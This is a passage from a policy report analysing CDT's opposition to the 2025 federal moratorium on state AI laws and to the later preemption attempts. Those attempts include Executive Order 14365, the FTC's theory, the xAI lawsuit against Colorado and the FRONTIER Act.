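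Hall argued for removing the moratorium on this ground in a CDT article of May 20, "Throw the AI Regulations Ban Out With the Byrd Bath Water." Weil (2025) made a similar case in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, writing that it "strains credulity" to call a nationwide ban on state AI regulation a necessary condition of spending $500 million on the Commerce Department's computers. Chilson had argued that the moratorium would help the government spend the money efficiently. This is hard to accept, since the way the department buys software has little to do with whether Colorado employers explain their hiring decisions.

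The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found that the rewritten text satisfied the Byrd rule, Inside Global Tech reported. The ruling, which Axios (2025) covered on June 22, meant that the provision would not need 60 votes. Hall could still have been right about the House version, which had no broadband condition, but the ruling removed the opponents' easiest way to defeat the moratorium.

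*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) identified two further procedural issues on which MacDonough had apparently not ruled, including the effect on existing BEAD money. Shortly before the ruling, Aboulafia and Hall had called the moratorium "procedurally unlawful" but based most of their argument on its effects, so CDT could keep opposing it without a favorable ruling.

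### The letters CDT signed

CDT joined three coalition letters against the moratorium. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led two of them: a letter dated May 19 and *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sent to the Senate and dated June 25. The Leadership Conference organized the third, on civil rights.

| Date in 2025 | Organizer | Sent to | Signers, including CDT | Main claim |
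|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Demand Progress | House leaders and members of Congress | 141 | States are filling a gap left by Congress, and the moratorium would give AI companies immunity |
| June 12 | The Leadership Conference | Senators | 60 | The moratorium would obstruct civil rights enforcement and "cannot be saved through edits" |
| June 25 | Demand Progress | Senate leaders and members | 143 | No version is acceptable, and the broadband condition makes it worse |

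The June 25 total counts National Nurses United once, although it appears twice on the list. The June letter reused much of the May text and added only two signers, the Center for American Progress Action Fund and the Tech Oversight Project, so it shows that the coalition stayed together but not that opposition was growing. Both Demand Progress letters called the moratorium a "total immunity provision," although the House text exempted criminal penalties.

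### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's most important opponent in the Senate. She worried about its effect on state laws protecting children's online safety and consumer privacy. At the end of June, she agreed with Cruz to cut the pause from ten years to five and to exempt more state laws, according to Inside Privacy. The new exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law written specifically for AI could easily have failed that test.

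The Leadership Conference urged senators to reject the compromise and said it would count the vote in its ratings of them. The deal then collapsed during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Blackburn joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

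The 99 to 1 margin exaggerates how strongly the Senate opposed the moratorium. Tillis cast the only vote against removing it, so even Cruz, who had championed it for weeks, voted for removal. Many senators may simply have seen that the moratorium was lost. The whole budget bill passed by 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, so its backers could not lose any more Republicans over a side issue.

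For that reason, Republican opponents probably mattered more than CDT. Besides Blackburn, they included 17 governors, including Tennessee's. Forty attorneys general also objected, as did legislators from all 50 states. Matsui (2025), a House Democrat, put the number of legislators at 260. These officials had won elections and could say that Congress was taking away their powers. CDT led none of the coalition letters it signed, and most of the other signers were unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates with limited influence over Republican senators.

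CDT contributed detailed arguments about automated decisions and disability, which were less prominent in Blackburn's objections. Aboulafia and Hall also correctly predicted that if the moratorium failed, its supporters would try to put a similar one into other must-pass bills. After the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working toward preemption.

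## How does CDT's position bear on the preemption attempts since the moratorium failed?

Supporters of the moratorium tried again within months through the annual defense bill, much as Aboulafia and Hall had predicted. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and in 2026 the dispute spread to a federal court, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and new bills in Congress. CDT opposed the order. Research for this report found no CDT statement, testimony or court brief on the 2026 attempts, though some may exist.

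| Attempt | Legal means | Latest known status | CDT's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Act of Congress | Congress left preemption out | No separate statement found |
| Executive Order 14365, December 11, 2025 | Instructions to federal agencies | Agencies had missed some deadlines by June 2026 | Opposed |
| xAI's suit against Colorado, April 2026 | Challenge in federal court | Enforcement of the 2024 act blocked as of June 22 | None found |
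| FTC policy statement, 2026 | Agency's reading of an existing law | Proposed | None found |
| White House framework, March 20, 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Not enacted | None found |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Draft bill | Sponsors reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act | None found |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23, 2026 | Bill in the House | In committee, with a revised outline released November 19 | None found |

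### The defense bill and the executive order

Ted Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead." House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then planned to add a version to the defense bill, and Trump endorsed a moratorium, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Alan Butler runs EPIC, CDT's ally in Colorado. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill would have needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Even the lawmakers drafting the bill did not support the moratorium, and prominent Republican governors opposed it. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) attributes the executive order to the failure of this attempt.

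An executive order can direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot repeal a state law or give an agency new powers, so Executive Order 14365 works indirectly. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that burden innovation (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). It also calls for the president's advisers to draft preemption legislation that would spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

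States with "onerous" AI laws would lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Butler doubts that the Commerce Department can impose the BEAD condition on its own, since Cruz had tried to get Congress to impose much the same one. That inference is reasonable, but a failed bill doesn't prove that an agency lacks the power. The answer depends on how much discretion the broadband statute gives the department.

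The order also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Butler objects that the commission regulates communications providers and has no authority over AI companies. An employer's scoring software, for example, is hard to describe as a communications service.

In its *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025), CDT called the order a reckless attempt to remove accountability "through threats and bluster." Givens told Bloomberg that the order was "designed to chill state-level action" while doing nothing about the harms AI systems cause, and that states protecting their residents should not face "threats of legal attacks."

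The last point is too broad, because a state law that violates the Constitution should be open to challenge even if its purpose is good. The argument about chilling is stronger, because a legislature may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or protect a grant even if the state would probably win in court. But there is little evidence that this has happened. States had enacted somewhat fewer AI laws by July 2026 than by the same time a year earlier, and Colorado weakened its act in May, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024.

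### The lawsuit against Colorado

Butler argued that the Justice Department cannot challenge state laws on its own and would most likely join cases brought by others. The first claim is too broad, since the federal government sued Arizona over its immigration law in 2010 and the Supreme Court struck down most of the provisions it reviewed. But the government could rely on detailed federal immigration statutes in that case, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI.

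Butler's prediction fits what happened in Colorado. After xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department intervened against the state's 2024 act. By June 22, a pause and a court order had stopped the state from enforcing it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which also found that agencies had missed deadlines under the executive order. The block made little practical difference to job applicants because Colorado had already replaced the act with SB 26-189, whose duties begin in January 2027. A challenge would have to reach the new law to affect applicants.

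The executive order suggests two constitutional arguments against laws of this kind. One is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Colorado's rules might force a national software company to change its product, but that alone is unlikely to make them unconstitutional. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the producers were in other states.

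The other argument is that required disclosures violate the First Amendment. Courts usually give states more leeway to make companies disclose plain facts about their own services, such as a notice that an employer uses scoring software. A law that made a company publish its opinion of the risks its model creates would be more vulnerable to this challenge.

Neither argument depends on a federal AI law, so a state could lose in court even if Congress never preempted any state law. CDT's objection that only Congress can preempt state laws would not help the state in such a case. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that legal experts thought the order was unlikely to succeed in court.

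### The FTC's theory

The executive order directs the FTC to apply its ban on deceptive practices to state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." The theory is that a company forced by state law to give false answers could not obey both that law and the federal ban, so federal law would prevail through conflict preemption. The order cites Colorado's 2024 act as an example, on the ground that avoiding unequal effects on different groups might require false results. The FTC later proposed the policy statement that Arnold & Porter warned could complicate compliance in Colorado.

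Butler replied in December 2025 that no state had a law requiring such alterations, and that the FTC's statute would not preempt one anyway. The FTC's theory fits hiring software badly. Suppose a vendor finds that its program marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, many of them disabled, and reduces the penalty. If gaps don't predict job performance, the new scores are more accurate than the old ones. If they do, there may be a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. But federal disability law also restricts hiring criteria that screen out disabled people, so the FTC's theory could conflict with that law as well as with state law.

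SB 26-189 is an even less suitable target because it doesn't let applicants demand a different score and mostly leaves discrimination to existing law. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts, which would decide what the FTC's statute preempts, but the statement could still make companies and legislatures more cautious.

Givens told Congress in January 2026 that functioning federal agencies, including the FTC, were important for issuing guidance and enforcing the law, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *January U.S. Newsletter* (2026). CDT therefore wants an active FTC, but that does not show whether it supports this proposal.

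### The return to Congress

Some supporters of preemption preferred a limited pause by statute. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), sent in January, a group of organizations asked Congress to preempt certain AI-specific state laws temporarily while it developed a lasting framework. The request is more modest than the 2025 moratorium, but it would still suspend state laws before Congress had replaced them, which was CDT's main objection to the moratorium.

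The White House published its own framework on March 20, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard." According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon." It would also stop them from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, but would leave general child-protection laws in place. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) adds that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits and would not create a new federal rulemaking agency.

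The provision on lawful uses matters most for automated decisions. Scoring applicants is lawful, so an employer could argue that a duty to explain every rejection unduly burdens that practice. The provision's wording resembles the "undue or disproportionate burden" test in Blackburn's abandoned compromise with Cruz and would leave courts with a similar problem.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft could have displaced several state laws that impose duties on developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Preempting state rules on development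 would be more likely to displace a hiring-software vendor's duty to document its training data than an employer's duty to notify applicants.

More than 130 organizations opposed the draft in a June 18 letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They liked its funding for worker training and its transparency rules for the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass those on their own merits. Demand Progress organized two of the letters CDT signed in 2025, but that doesn't establish CDT's view of this draft. The Institute for Law & AI supported the draft's safety rules but judged the draft harmful overall because of its preemption.

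Obernolte and Trahan then reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and narrowed its preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version, endorsed the new one, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to the remaining preemption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

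### Would the FRONTIER Act reach a hiring law?

The federal duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ordinary hiring software takes far less computation to train. For example, fitting a simple scoring formula to 100,000 past applications, with 200 facts about each and 100 passes through the data, takes roughly 10 billion operations, about one ten-quadrillionth of the threshold.

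But the threshold determines which developers the bill regulates, not which state laws it blocks. Section 9, on state law, defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size, so the vendor of a small scoring program would qualify.

Most hiring laws fall outside Section 9 because of their subject matter. The section bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack. Biased hiring doesn't meet that definition, even if it affects millions of people.

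The bill would also let states regulate companies that use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection laws, if the states impose no substantive obligations on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. The table applies the July text to some possible state requirements.

| State requirement | Does Section 9 block it? |
|---|---|
| An employer must tell applicants that software will score them | No, because the bill preserves rules for companies that use AI |
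| An employer must give reasons and offer human review | No, for the same reason |
| A vendor must test its program for discrimination and give employers the results | Probably not, because the duty doesn't concern catastrophic risk |
| A vendor must report discrimination by its program to the attorney general | Probably not, but the wording on incidents leaves room for argument |
| A developer must publish its plan for preventing its model from helping to make weapons | Yes |

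The vendor's testing duty is less secure from preemption than the employer's duties, because it regulates how a developer evaluates a model and so isn't covered by the exception for laws on the use of AI. But the duty doesn't need an exception, because testing for discrimination falls outside the areas listed in Section 9.

The incident clause is looser because it covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without expressly limiting them to catastrophes. A vendor could try to call discrimination a safety incident, but that would be a stretch, since the clause's examples include stolen model weights and loss of control, and its heading refers to frontier AI.

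The sponsors' intention supports the narrow reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws that regulate the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Most of the protections CDT sought in Colorado would therefore survive, and its 2025 argument about losing protection from automated decisions is a weak objection to this bill.

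CDT's objection to suspending rules without replacing them applies better to the state laws on advanced models. The bill would give developers at least a year to publish the safety plans it requires, but Section 9 sets no later date for preemption to begin. In a statement included in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. That document does not quote CDT, but this doesn't show that CDT opposed the bill.

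### The dispute over a floor

On November 19, Trahan released a new outline that would make the preemption clause a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Trahan said in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it had not appeared by November 29. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

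The change gives up much of what the bill originally offered companies. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, they promised a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The technology trade group CCIA wants a single national standard and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions.

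Consumer groups accept the extra complexity so that states can respond to new problems. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) quotes the June letter: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." A strong floor might also reduce the number of conflicting rules, since states would have less reason to write their own.

Even so, a floor can lead to lawsuits. If federal law requires a yearly audit and a state requires a less thorough one every three months, it isn't obvious which law protects people more. Trahan's final text would need to include a test for courts to compare such laws, or states could still spend years defending stricter rules.

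CDT's statements put it closer to the consumer groups. In December 2025, Hall went further than that year's coalition letters, saying Congress had "considered and rejected" preemption and "should continue to reject" it. Taken literally, this rules out even a good federal ceiling. But Hall was responding to the executive order after Congress had refused to pass a moratorium, so the remark doesn't show how CDT would judge a strong federal law that displaced some state rules.

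In December 2025, CDT also opposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies seek temporary exemptions from federal regulations for their AI systems. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualized images made with xAI's Grok, CDT's Kate Ruane told Ars Technica that laws are "only as good as their enforcement" and that federal agencies must be willing to act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses her concern about enforcement by allowing state attorneys general to opt in and enforce its main duties if federal officials do not.

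EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's floor would change little for CDT's work on automated decisions. The bill sets minimum requirements for catastrophic risk but gives rejected job applicants no right to a notice, an explanation or an appeal, so those protections would still depend on the states.
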